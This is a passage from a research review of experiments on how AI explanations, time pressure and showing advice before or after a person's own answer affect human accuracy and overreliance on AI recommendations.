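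Some checks fail because the person has nothing to compare the recommendation with. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 online participants to read short biographies and decide which of five professions each person had. About half of the participants saw only the AI's answer, and the rest also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced that answer. The AI was right on about 74 per cent of the biographies, but the researchers did not tell participants this.

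They measured how difficult a biography was by how much people disagreed about it without AI:

difficulty = 1 − (share choosing the most common answer − 0.2) / 0.8

The 0.2 is the lowest share that the most common choice can have with five professions. If 80 per cent of people choose the same profession, the difficulty is 0.25, and if 60 per cent do, it is 0.5. Difficulty here means that several answers look plausible, whereas in the maze experiments it meant that finding the one clear answer took more work.

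Participants agreed with the AI's wrong answers far more often on difficult biographies. Highlights reduced this agreement on easy biographies, but the benefit shrank as difficulty increased, a statistically significant interaction. For the hardest biographies, the fitted curves suggest that highlights made people agree with the AI's wrong answers slightly more often, but the evidence for this harm is weak. Zhang and colleagues also compared answers given with and without AI separately for easy, medium and hard biographies. At every level of difficulty, the effect of the AI did not differ significantly between people who saw highlights and people who didn't. The two groups were about equally accurate on the hardest biographies.

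Zhang and colleagues reason that highlights help people spot a mistake only if they already have a good idea of the answer. They therefore think such explanations are best used for large numbers of easy decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation, where people usually have little time per case. But their participants had no deadline. Someone who has had only a few seconds to read a biography may not have formed an opinion yet, so a case that is easy for an unhurried reader may be hard for them.

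### What reading costs in seconds

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much time explanations add. Its 95 participants, 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers, judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, such as praise for effort rather than talent. GPT-4 supplied the recommendations and explanations, and the researchers chose cases so that it was right 80 per cent of the time. Each participant judged 20 cases with each display, with no time limit.

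| Display | Seconds per case, tutors | Seconds per case, online workers | Accuracy, tutors | Accuracy, online workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.7 | 7.2 | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Recommendation only | 5.9 | 6.9 | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| With a written reason | 10.3 | 11.9 | 72.6% | 74.8% |
| With highlights | 11.1 | 12.6 | 70.7% | 76.2% |
| With both | 11.9 | 12.1 | 72.9% | 76.8% |

Participants took no longer with the recommendation alone than without AI. Explanations added 4.5 to 6 seconds per case, nearly doubling the time, and did not significantly improve accuracy. Even if the 2.6-point improvement from showing both kinds of explanation is real, it is at most half a percentage point per extra second, so the extra reading is worthwhile only if *v* is below about 0.005. With a queue of cases, participants would have done far better to use those seconds on the next case, which took 6 or 7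 seconds with only the recommendation.

The formula also shows where the small improvement came from. If a person considers every recommendation, *c* is the share of wrong ones they do not follow, and *r* is the share of right ones they reject. With only the recommendation, the online workers had a *c* of 0.245 and an *r* of 0.134. The gain from checking is then 0.2 × 0.245 − 0.8 × 0.134 = −0.058, which matches the table, where they score 5.8 points below the AI's 80 per cent. With both kinds of explanation, *c* fell to 0.161 and *r* to 0.083. The workers followed the AI more, so they caught fewer of its mistakes but also rejected fewer of its right answers, and their accuracy rose because the AI was usually right. Across both groups, written reasons significantly increased overreliance and reduced underreliance, while highlights had no significant effect on either.

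The times run from one submitted answer to the next, so they include reading the tutor's message and thinking about it. They show that explanations slowed people down, but not how much of the explanations people read. Chen and colleagues ask whether overloaded teachers would follow the AI and skip the explanations.

Other experiments have also found that explanations add little accuracy. Haag (2026) combined results from 7,706 participants who had worked with an AI's recommendation, either alone or with an explanation, in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. Explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations. When Haag excluded studies with a high risk of bias, the improvement was 0.07 and no longer statistically significant. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, where the standard deviation between participants was mostly around 10 percentage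 points, an improvement of 0.09 would be about one point. Haag did not analyze decision time, so the results don't show how much longer people took when they had explanations. Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation, although the results varied considerably between studies.

### How much people read when they have time

Most experiments on explanations assume that participants read them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) made the same assumption in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, which compared ways of presenting explanations, but found that participants often spent very little time on them.

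The participants used a table of grades, credits and personal circumstances to predict whether a university student would graduate or drop out. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and answered again. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw how much each item in the table influenced the AI's recommendation, shown as highlights, a bar chart or text. The analysis covers 283 people, who had no deadline and were not told whether their answers were right.

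The median time for the second answer was 5.9 seconds, and the mean was 13.2 seconds because a few people took several minutes. Participants spent less than 5 seconds on the explanation in 44.8 per cent of cases. In the second round of the study, which used bar charts and texts, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the option that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of the participants who passed an ordinary attention check in the questionnaire, 87 per cent did not follow the hidden instruction.

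Some of the 87 per cent may still have read explanations. The hidden instruction came with the easiest student, and the AI had agreed with all participants' first answers, so they had little reason to look further. Someone could also have read the instruction and decided not to give an obviously wrong answer. Spillner and colleagues concluded that the test was a poor measure of whether people took the task seriously, but that most participants had not read every explanation in detail.

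People paid more attention when the AI contradicted them. When it agreed with their first answer, they took only 54 per cent as long over their second. Compared with seeing no explanation, people took 1.9 times as long with highlights, 3.2 times with a bar chart and 4 times with a text, although all three contained the same information. Much of the extra time was probably spent getting through a longer explanation.

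Participants were right 75 per cent of the time when they gave their second answer within 2 seconds, and 67 per cent of the time when they took over 20. They may well have taken longer on students they were unsure about, so this doesn't show that reading is harmful, but it does show that they could do reasonably well without reading much. The recommendation raised their accuracy from 65.5 to 72.3 per cent. They could have reached 73 per cent, the AI's own accuracy, by accepting every recommendation without reading anything.

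When the AI disagreed with their first answer, participants switched in 43 per cent of cases. They switched in 48 per cent of the cases where the AI's recommendation would have corrected a mistake and in 34 per cent of those where it was wrong, so their relative AI reliance (RAIR) was 0.48 and their relative self-reliance (RSR) was 0.66. They could therefore tell good recommendations from bad ones only to some extent.

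### Reading under a deadline

Eye tracking, or a display that records which parts a person opens, could show whether people in a hurry read explanations. Searches found no eye-tracking data on people reading an AI's explanation under a deadline, though some may exist. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study with three radiologists, examined how boxes drawn around suspected findings on chest X-rays affect the way radiologists search the images. It did not examine deadlines, and although the luggage screeners who uncovered images with the mouse had a time limit, they uncovered only the luggage. A version of that experiment in which people also had to uncover the AI's reasons would directly test whether hurried people read explanations.

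Without data on whether people read explanations, the claim that people under pressure leave them unread is an inference from how quickly they answer. The inference is plausible because reading takes time. At an assumed four words a second, a 120-word hotel review takes 30 seconds to read, the full length of Haduong and Smith's countdown. Someone who handles such a review in 20 seconds has skimmed or skipped something, but they may have skipped the explanation, skipped half of the review, or skimmed both without comparing them. The remedy depends on which happened. A shorter explanation would help someone who ran out of time to read it, but not someone who never compares it with the case.

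Spillner and colleagues' results also suggest that a deadline may change reading less than one would expect. If people without a time limit already spend less than 5 seconds on nearly half of the explanations, a deadline has little reading time to cut. It would matter most when the AI contradicts the person, because people without a time limit slow down then.

### How a skimmed explanation can mislead

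An explanation that nobody reads properly can still mislead, because a glance at it may be enough to make the AI look competent.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues studied how this impression might arise. Two hundred online participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than 15,000 dollars, first alone and then with a model's recommendation. About half of them also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the recommendation. The model was 98 per cent accurate in tests, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right on only half of the cars in the experiment. Participants got no feedback on their answers. On average, each participant gave up one right answer for a wrong recommendation and corrected 0.6 wrong answers.

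Afterwards, participants rated how clearly the AI had shown its reasoning, how competent it was and how responsible it was for the outcome. Those who found the reasoning clearer tended to rate the AI as more competent and more responsible, and both ratings were associated with giving up right answers for wrong ones. But among people who gave similar ratings for competence and responsibility, those who found the reasoning clearer were misled less often. In the researchers' model, this direct path has a coefficient of −0.26, while the paths through competence and responsibility add up to 0.43. Overall, a clearer impression of the reasoning was therefore associated with being misled more often (0.17). It was also associated with correcting mistakes, to almost exactly the same degree.

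These results fit the idea that explanations make an AI look competent, but do not prove it. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations and collected the ratings after the task, so people may have rated the AI highly because they had already followed it. Seeing an explanation correlated only weakly (0.105) with the number of right answers people gave up, which could easily be chance with 200 people. The experiment had no deadline, and the researchers did not record whether participants read the explanations.

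Spillner and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, because they recorded how often people switched to the AI's answer with each explanation format. People spent the most time on text explanations, which were especially persuasive for participants with no previous experience of AI. With text, these participants switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3 per cent of cases) as when it was right (76.7 per cent). Participants with experience of AI switched in 36.9 per cent of cases when it was wrong and 51.1 per cent when it was right. The groups are small and the analysis is exploratory, but it shows that people can spend longer on an explanation without checking it.

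*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* varied how persuasive the explanations were meant to be. It gave 320 participants recommendations from GPT-4o, a language model, on whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. In initial tests, the model was right in roughly 67 to 76 per cent of cases. Participants saw the recommendation either alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, and learned after each answer whether they were right.

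The explanations did not make participants significantly more accurate, but led them to follow the AI more often, significantly so with the neutral text. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Participants who saw only the recommendation were better at telling the AI's good answers from its bad ones. More persuasive wording did not increase reliance further. The researchers suspect that participants found the extreme version unconvincing.

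The extremely persuasive explanations also made people slower, although they were about as long as the others. The measured times exclude the wait while the words appeared. At the speed the researchers used, a 100-word text takes about 6 seconds to appear, and participants could not answer before it was complete. A person with a deadline would lose this time as well as the extra time spent on the decision, and accuracy did not improve in this experiment.

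## Experiments that test explanations with and without a deadline

To measure how a deadline changes the value of an explanation, researchers need to test people with and without an explanation, both under a deadline and without one. Most of the experiments described so far vary either the time limit for people who see a recommendation without an explanation, or the explanation for people who have no time limit. The few experiments that vary both use different tasks, explanations and advisers, and their results disagree.

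### Three possible outcomes

The effect of an explanation is the accuracy of people who see it with the recommendation, minus the accuracy of people who see the recommendation alone. A combined experiment measures this difference with and without a deadline. Suppose that an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 76 per cent when there is plenty of time, and that a deadline cuts the accuracy of people without the explanation to 64 per cent. The deadline can then affect people with the explanation in three ways, shown here with invented figures.

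| Outcome under the deadline | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Effect of the explanation | What the deadline cost people with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benefit persists | 64% | 70% | +6 points | 6 points |
| The benefit disappears | 64% | 64% | 0 | 12 points |
| The explanation does harm | 64% | 60% | −4 points | 16 points |

A larger drop in the last column doesn't necessarily mean that the explanation hurt people. In the second row, the deadline reduces accuracy twice as much for people with the explanation as for people without it, but both groups are equally accurate under the deadline. To show harm, an experiment has to compare people with and without the explanation under the same deadline.

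It is also hard to measure how much a deadline changes the benefit of explanations, because the change is a difference between two differences and carries the random error of all four groups. With equal groups, its standard error is twice that of the explanation's average effect, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many people. Haag's combined estimate of the benefit of explanations was 0.09 standard deviations. If a deadline removed that benefit entirely, an experiment with separate people in each group would need about 15,000 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. Experiments in which each person works both with and without a deadline need fewer participants, but with a few hundred they can detect only large changes.

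### Hotel reviews with a 30-second limit

The hotel review experiment has most of this design. In the 2025 version of their paper, Haduong and Smith report results for 302 workers in the United States. Of these, 99 saw only the AI recommendation, 102 saw it with highlighted words, and 101 saw it with a written reason of fewer than 50 words. Each worker judged 24 reviews, eight under each of three payment rules. The basic rule paid 50 US cents for each correct answer, the second also deducted 80 cents for each wrong one, and the third paid the 50 cents only for a correct answer within 30 seconds. Workers got feedback on their answers only for two practice reviews, and the AI was wrong on one of those.

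Workers spent about 20 seconds on a review under the time limit, compared with about 30 seconds otherwise. The researchers describe these changes in RAIR, the share of first mistakes that people corrected when the AI was right, and RSR, the share of right first answers that they kept when the AI was wrong:

| What workers saw | With the basic bonus | With the 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | Point of comparison | RAIR hardly changed, RSR fell |
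| Highlights | RAIR lower than with the recommendation only | RAIR and RSR both fell |
| Written reason | RAIR and RSR higher than with the recommendation only | RAIR and RSR both fell significantly |

The written reasons fit the second outcome, since they helped workers under the basic rule but the time limit cancelled the gain. The drops in RAIR (p = 0.028) and RSR (p = 0.009) remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The highlights look more like the third outcome. They lowered RAIR even under the basic rule, and it fell further under the time limit, while it changed little for workers who saw only the recommendation. But the researchers report no significant difference between highlights and no explanation, so the evidence of harm is only descriptive.

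The paper reports that written reasons made workers slightly more accurate overall than highlights or no explanation, and that the difference was highly significant (a p-value of about 0.0000002). But the appendix gives the same accuracy figures for all three groups: 52 per cent before the advice and 55 after it under the basic rule, and 51 and 52 under the time limit. These can't all be right if the groups differed. By a rough calculation, a p-value that small would also need a gap of around 7 percentage points, which is more than slight. It is therefore unclear whether written reasons still improved accuracy under the time limit.

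The experiment doesn't directly test whether the time limit changed the effect of the explanations either. Its regression models have one coefficient for pressure and one for explanation, but none for the combination. The drop was significant only in the group given written reasons, but this doesn't show that the drops differed between groups. RAIR, like RSR, rests on only about two cases per worker under each rule, so by chance alone one worker's RAIR has a standard deviation of about 0.35. With 100 workers per group, the time limit would have to change RAIR by about 14 percentage points more in one group than in another for the difference to be significant.

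### Whether hurried workers leaned on the AI

Haduong and Smith conclude that the time limit stressed workers and made them rely more on the AI, which lowered RAIR, RSR and accuracy. One worker reported simply accepting the AI's answers under the time limit. But people who rely more on an AI should accept more of its correct advice, which would raise RAIR.

RAIR and RSR together show what changed. The AI was right on half of the reviews and workers' first answers were right about half of the time, so about a quarter of the cases were ones where only the AI was right, and another quarter were ones where only the worker was. Workers switched at a rate of RAIR in the first kind of case and 1 − RSR in the second. If the two kinds are equally common, then

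share of disagreements in which workers followed the AI = (RAIR + 1 − RSR) / 2

ability to tell right advice from wrong = RAIR − (1 − RSR) = RAIR + RSR − 1

A group with a RAIR of 0.5 and an RSR of 0.7 switches to the AI's answer in 50 per cent of disagreements where the AI is right and 30 per cent of those where it is wrong. If each kind of disagreement makes up a quarter of all cases, the group follows the AI in 40 per cent of disagreements, and the advice raises its accuracy by about 5 percentage points. If a deadline lowers both measures by 0.1, the group still follows the AI in 40 per cent of disagreements, but it switches equally often whether the AI is right or wrong, so the advice no longer raises its accuracy.

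A fall in both measures therefore shows that people became worse at choosing when to follow the AI. It also shows that they followed the AI more often, but only if RSR fell by more than RAIR. The results for workers who saw only the recommendation fit the researchers' interpretation, since their RSR fell and their RAIR barely changed. With highlights and written reasons, whether the results fit depends on which measure fell further.

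The averages may also hide two kinds of hurried worker, since accepting the recommendation and keeping one's first answer are both quick. If half of a group always accepted and the other half never switched, both RAIR and RSR would be 0.5. Two workers reported relying on the AI heavily or entirely in the timed cases, and seven said they had guessed or followed their gut feeling at some point in the experiment.

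Workers who trusted the AI more had lower RAIR and higher RSR, meaning they took less of its right advice and resisted more of its wrong advice. Both results are the opposite of what one would expect, which makes the reliance measures look doubtful. Workers reported their trust after the task, so their experience may have shaped their answers, but that does not obviously explain the pattern.

### Why the written reasons stopped helping

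The simplest explanation is that workers with written reasons had too little time to read. Assuming four words a second, as before, an 80-word review takes 20 seconds and a 50-word reason about 12 more, slightly over the 30-second limit. The longest reviews, at 120 words, would take about 42 seconds with a reason and 30 without, which still fits. The limit could therefore rush workers with written reasons but not the others.

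But the written reasons also became less useful when time was not short. Under the rule that took away 80 cents for a wrong answer, workers spent 40 per cent longer on their first answer and 10 per cent longer on the advice than under the basic rule. Even so, when they saw written reasons, their RAIR fell by 5 per cent on average and their RSR by 8 per cent. Haduong and Smith suspect that the risk of losing money made workers more sceptical of advice whose reasons can sound generic.

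ChatGPT could have defended either verdict, but its reason may still have contained a clue about whether the verdict was right. If a review is vague, it offers few details to support an argument that it is genuine, and a careful reader might notice that the argument is weak. Noticing this requires comparing the reason closely with the review, which a hurried reader is likely to skip.

### Vehicles and a display of the aid's calculations

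Human-factors researchers have found a benefit from explanations that seems to persist under a tighter time limit. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, first published online in 2023, participants assigned uninhabited vehicles, such as drones, to missions. An automated aid recommended one of two vehicles, and participants accepted or rejected its advice. They decided after 25 seconds in one condition and after 12 in the other, and the aid showed either a little or a lot of its reasoning. Every condition had a time limit.

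Participants used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload when the time limit was 12 seconds. With greater transparency, they used the advice more accurately, trusted the aid more and found it easier to use. But transparency did not make up for the effects of the shorter limit.

Transparency's failure to offset time pressure may be an example of the first of the three outcomes, in which the benefit persists. In the invented table, the explanation in the first row doesn't reduce the loss caused by the deadline at all, but it still adds 6 points, so someone choosing a display for hurried operators would want it. Tatasciore and Loft conclude that time pressure can affect how people process highly transparent information. If it had seriously impaired that processing, one would expect the benefit of transparency to be smaller at 12 seconds. The failure to offset time pressure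 doesn't show that it was. A smaller benefit at 12 seconds remains possible, though, because a benefit averaged over both time limits can be smaller at one of them.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes the display in a related experiment with 131 students. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others can detect it, and lower scores are better. Each mission has its own weights for these capabilities. Factors such as rain, which participants can see on a map, change a vehicle's scores if they lie on its route.

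Suppose travel time counts for 80 per cent of the decision. Vehicle 1 scores 20 and vehicle 2 scores 25, but rain on vehicle 1's route adds 10, bringing its score to 30, so vehicle 2 is better. If the aid leaves out the rain, it recommends vehicle 1. The low-transparency display shows the recommendation and how much importance the aid gave each capability. The high-transparency display also shows a bar for each vehicle's score, with symbols above it for the factors the aid took into account. Vehicle 1's bar shows a score of 20 and no rain symbol, while the map shows rain on its route. A participant who compares the two can find the mistake without working out the whole mission.

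The aid was right 75 per cent of the time, and participants had up to 25 seconds per mission. In 10 per cent of the missions where it was right, the researchers put a mistake in the display that was too small to change the answer, so that people could not simply reject the advice whenever they noticed an error.

### Where the gain from transparency came from

With high transparency, the students in the 2024 experiment accepted more of the aid's correct recommendations, made correct decisions faster and reported a lower workload. They did not reject more of its wrong recommendations, and they were more inclined to agree with the aid in general. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports the same pattern in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, where most of the gain came from accepting correct advice, but transparency did not change workload.

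Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six experiments with this task, including Tatasciore and Loft's. Greater transparency made people better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, again because they accepted more of the right ones. They caught no more of the aid's mistakes, even though the display contained the information they needed to do so.

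How much this pattern helps depends on how often the aid is right. In one of the 2025 experiments the aid was right 80 per cent of the time, and high transparency raised the share of right recommendations that people accepted from 88 to 92 per cent. This adds 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 percentage points to overall accuracy. Because only a fifth of the recommendations were wrong, the share of wrong recommendations that people rejected would have to fall by 16 points to cancel this gain. With an aid that is right half the time, as in the hotel experiment, a fall of 4 points would cancel the same rise in acceptance. An explanation that mainly makes people agree more can therefore look helpful in the vehicle task and useless in the hotel task.

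Participants may have accepted more right advice without catching more mistakes because confirming a calculation is easier than noticing what is missing from it. A participant can look at three bars, see that the recommended vehicle scores highest on the capability that matters most, and accept. To notice that the calculation leaves out rain, they have to go back to the map and check each factor on the route against the bars. They are more likely to skip that step under a 12-second limit.

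The results of *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* fit this account. Participants could give up a small part of their pay to verify the aid's advice with a calculator. Greater transparency made them verify less often and did not make their decisions more accurate. They may have treated the aid's displayed reasoning as a substitute for checking the advice.

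People do seem to find mistakes in such a display when they expect them. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an earlier experiment in which participants learned before each block of missions how reliable the aid was. Transparency helped them reject wrong advice when they knew the aid was less reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable. The paper on that experiment, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, notes that transparency usually improves accuracy, though some studies have found no benefit, and at least one found that people did worse because they agreed with the advice too readily.

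Other experiments suggest that the benefit of transparency depends on practice and attention. In the second 2025 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, 88 students completed three blocks of 50 missions, with up to 30 seconds per mission. High transparency made no difference in the first block. By the third, students with high transparency told right from wrong advice better than those with low transparency and made correct decisions faster. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) reports that transparency improved accuracy only for people with good attention control, the ability to focus on relevant information and ignore distractions. If a deadline leaves people with less attention to spare, it could reduce the benefit too, but the study didn't test this.

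Participants did not always want the extra information, even when they could have it without penalty. When Tatasciore and colleagues let them choose the display for each mission, they picked high transparency only 41 per cent of the time, and about a fifth of participants never picked it. In the first experiment, those who switched between displays chose high transparency for missions they rated as harder (5.5 on a ten-point scale, compared with 3.9 for the rest). Having the choice did not improve accuracy over either fixed display.

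### Searching a crowded picture

The third experiment to combine explanations with a time limit comes from a master's thesis, *Investigating the Temporal Aspects of AI Explanations* (Greinecker, 2025). In it, 239 online participants looked for the character Waldo in crowded *Where's Waldo?* pictures. An AI suggested whether Waldo was in each picture, and half of the decisions had a time limit. Sixty participants saw only the suggestion, 60 also saw how confident the AI was, 60 also saw mock-up highlights in the style of LIME, and 59 saw all three.

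The time limit made participants less accurate, less confident, and more likely to follow the AI's suggestion. The highlights made them faster and also more likely to follow the AI, but no more accurate. The thesis reports these effects separately, so it is unclear whether the highlights worked differently under the time limit. If the effects simply add up, participants followed the AI most when they had both highlights and a time limit.

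The increase in participants following the AI came mainly when it rightly said that Waldo was in the picture and when it wrongly said that he wasn't. The first is easy to understand, because a highlight on the right spot lets a participant find Waldo at a glance. But no highlight can show that he is absent, so checking that suggestion means searching the whole picture, as with the luggage aid's reports of no weapon. The highlights still seem to have made people more willing to accept the suggestion. Greinecker warns that highlights could likewise lead a doctor to accept a wrong suggestion that a patient has no tumour.

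Several other recent experiments come close to this design but leave out one part. Hua and colleagues varied viewing time but gave everyone the same recommendation without an explanation. *The impact of time constraints on moral decision making* compared two time limits with and without AI advice, but did not test explanations. In *From Recommendations to Decisions*, another master's thesis, 94 people played an educational puzzle game for eight minutes. Of those who got no recommendations, 42.4 per cent finished, compared with 13.1 per cent of those who got them. Players with recommendations may have lost time reading them, and 65 per cent of the participants who received explanations described an interruption to their flow. But everyone had the same time limit, so the experiment cannot show whether the recommendations would have been less harmful without one.

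### Information to check or a case for the answer

These results could disagree because the explanations contain different information. The vehicle display shows the aid's calculation and changes visibly when the aid makes a mistake. A hurried person might still benefit from it, for instance by checking only the capability with the greatest weight. The written reasons in the hotel experiment support whichever verdict ChatGPT was given, so they do little for a hurried person except persuade them.

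The picture search gives the best support for this account, because people followed both suggestions even though the same highlights let them quickly check only one. Experiments without a deadline also support it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, written reasons made people agree with more recommendations, and much of the extra agreement was with wrong ones. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier findings that people given long written explanations tend to believe those that sound plausible, without closely examining their accuracy or logic.

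The vehicle experiments give less support than one might expect to the idea that explanations help people check recommendations. If the display worked by exposing mistakes, people should have rejected more wrong recommendations, and on average they did not. In the earlier formula for when checking is worthwhile, transparency lowered *r*, the share of right recommendations that people reject, and left *c*, the share of mistakes that they catch, about the same. That is still useful, since people need to know when to accept advice as well as when to refuse it. But an explanation that simply made a good case for the answer could also lower *r*. Only the fact that *c* did not fall similarly suggests that people were checking.

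People may also need a recommendation before they can use the extra information. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues showed participants in the vehicle task additional information with or without a recommendation. Participants seemed to examine the information more closely without a recommendation, but it improved their decisions only when they had one. A recommendation may show people which comparison to make, or the information may mostly have helped participants accept advice that was usually right.

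The hotel and vehicle experiments differ in several other ways that could explain their results. The vehicle column's entries for accuracy, practice and feedback come from the related 2024 and 2025 experiments.

| | Hotel reviews | Vehicle missions |
|---|---|---|
| How often the AI was right | 50% | 75 to 80% |
| Practice | 2 reviews | 20 missions without the aid, after a training presentation |
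| Feedback during the task | None | After every mission |
| Own answer before the advice | Yes | No |
| Shorter time condition | 30 seconds to earn the bonus | 12 seconds instead of 25 |

The AI's accuracy alone could produce much of the difference, as the calculation above shows. Practice could too, because vehicle participants needed about a hundred missions before transparency clearly helped them, and the hotel workers judged only 24 reviews. Feedback would have let vehicle participants learn that their aid was usually right and what its mistakes looked like, while the hotel workers could not learn that theirs was wrong half the time. The content of the explanations is also a plausible cause, but none of these experiments varied it while holding the AI's accuracy and the amount of practice constant.

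The reasons in Swaroop and colleagues' alien task were easy to check, but the experiment cannot show what they added because participants always saw the reason and the recommendation together. The researchers varied whether the two appeared with the case or after the participant had answered.

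## Showing the recommendation before or after the person's own answer

Swaroop and colleagues showed participants the recommended medicine and the reason for it either alongside the case (AI-before) or after they had made their own choice (AI-after). Under time pressure, AI-before was quicker and AI-after led to less overreliance, so the better order depends on how harmful a delay would be compared with a mistake.

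### Why the order could matter

With AI-before, participants can check that the recommended medicine's rule fits the symptoms without working through the rules for the other medicines. This saves time, but they can anchor on the AI's answer because they see it first. With AI-after, participants have to work out the case themselves and then look at the AI's answer, which takes longer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos proposed the answer-first design in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) as one of several "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think before they accept advice. Green and Chen had tested a similar arrangement in 2019. Early experiments with lay participants produced different results on how much answering first helps. According to *Who Goes First?*, Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong advice when they answered first, Green and Chen found a marginal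 gain in performance, and Fogliato and colleagues found no difference between the orders in a 2021 experiment.

A person's own first answer is useful partly because it is independent evidence. Suppose each case has two possible answers, the person alone is right 70 per cent of the time, the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree in 62 per cent of cases, and the shared answer will be right in 90 per cent of those. A person who answers first can move on quickly when the AI agrees and spend the remaining time on the other 38 per cent. A person who sees the recommendation first can't rely on agreement in this way, because the recommendation may have caused it.

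A deadline weakens this evidence. If rushing lowers the person's accuracy to 60 per cent, they disagree with the AI in 44 per cent of cases, which leaves more disagreements to resolve in less time. When they do agree, the shared answer is now right only 86 per cent of the time.

People may also pay too little attention to advice that comes after their own answer. *Who Goes First?* lists several reasons from psychology. People dislike wasting effort already spent, they look for evidence that supports what they think, and reopening a finished case takes effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption. People who reverse a decision also tend to regret it more, even when the reversal improves the outcome.

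Some evidence suggests that the order matters. Joaquin (2023), in *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice*, studied investment decisions for conservatism bias, the tendency to revise one's beliefs too little when new information arrives. People who received an algorithm's advice before deciding showed less of this bias than people who received it after a first decision or not at all.

### Switching the timers on and off

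In the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 online participants treated aliens in four five-minute shifts, with on-screen timers in every other shift. The researchers randomly chose who started with a timed shift. They had already excluded 44 people who failed the practice puzzles, so the results come from people who could follow the rules.

The AI recommended the best medicine for 60 per cent of aliens, and accepting every recommendation would have earned an average of 0.70 points per alien. Its first two recommendations were always correct, because earlier research had found that early mistakes can make people distrust an AI. Participants received no feedback after the practice puzzles. One group worked without AI, and another got AI-before, AI-after or no help, chosen at random for each alien.

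Participants were faster with AI-before than with AI-after, whether the timers were on or off. They took 39 seconds per alien with AI-before and 56 with AI-after when the timers were on, and 48 and 65 seconds when they were off. Average scores were between 0.72 and 0.75 in all four cases, with no significant difference between the two orders. The researchers had expected the timers to increase overreliance with AI-before, but the increase from 0.51 to 0.56 was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

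The likely reason is that habits formed under the timers persisted after the timers were removed. People whose first shift was untimed worked significantly faster in their second untimed shift than in their first. They had been through a timed shift in between, and they now performed much as they had with the timers on. The researchers think people learn a quick way of doing the task and keep it, even if it makes them less accurate.

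Practice could also make people faster, but it probably doesn't explain the whole change. In the second experiment, people who worked for 20 minutes with AI-before and never saw a timer averaged 76 seconds per alien. Untimed participants with AI-before in the first experiment had the same amount of practice over their four shifts but needed only 48 seconds. The five-minute shifts may have contributed, since they can feel rushed even without a clock.

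If such habits are common, experiments in which the same people work with and without a deadline will understate the deadline's effect. Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists and Haduong and Smith's workers all did both, so some may still have been hurrying when they had no deadline. A doctor might likewise keep accepting recommendations quickly after a rush has ended. The alien experiment took only 20 minutes, though, so we can't tell from it how long the habit lasts.

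### Separate groups with and without timers

In the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues gave each of 316 participants one 20-minute session, either with or without timers. Each group with AI had about 46 people, and each group without AI had about 20.

| | Score, no timers | Seconds per alien | Overreliance | Score, timers | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
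| AI-before | 0.77 | 76 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 41 | 0.59 |
| AI-after | 0.79 | 79 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 55 | 0.44 |

Without timers, the order made no significant difference to score, time or overreliance. With timers, AI-before was significantly quicker than AI-after (p = 0.02) and led to significantly more overreliance (p = 0.04), but the scores still did not differ. Timers significantly raised overreliance with AI-before, from 0.41 to 0.59 (p = 0.008). With AI-after, overreliance rose from 0.36 to 0.44, an increase the researchers call marginal.

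The evidence that AI-before led to more overreliance under time pressure is stronger than the evidence that the timers widened the gap between the two orders. The gap in overreliance grew from 0.05 without timers to 0.15 with them, but the published standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.09 for that increase of 0.10. The researchers tested the orders separately with and without timers and did not report a test of whether the gap changed.

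AI help raised scores much more under time pressure. The timers cut the score of people without AI from 0.66 to 0.51, but lowered the scores of both groups with AI by only 0.03. Both of these groups scored slightly above the 0.70 that the AI would have scored alone, although only the half of participants with less overreliance clearly beat it.

AI-after participants relied less on flawed advice than AI-before participants, yet they scored only 0.02 points more per alien, partly because there was little to gain. They accepted 15 percentage points fewer of the flawed recommendations, and 40 per cent of recommendations were flawed, so they rejected 6 more flawed recommendations per 100 aliens. Rejecting a second-best medicine can gain at most half a point, and rejecting a wrong one at most a full point. If the 6 were evenly divided between the two kinds, AI-after participants could have gained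 at most 4.5 points per 100 aliens, and only by finding the best medicine every time. The measured gain was 2 points per 100 aliens, which could easily be chance.

The timers may have slightly favoured AI-after, which gave people 20 seconds to reconsider on top of the 60 for their first answer. This extra time could explain some of the lower overreliance with AI-after. But 20 seconds is short for reading a reason and rechecking the rules, and a longer second limit might have helped people use the advice better.

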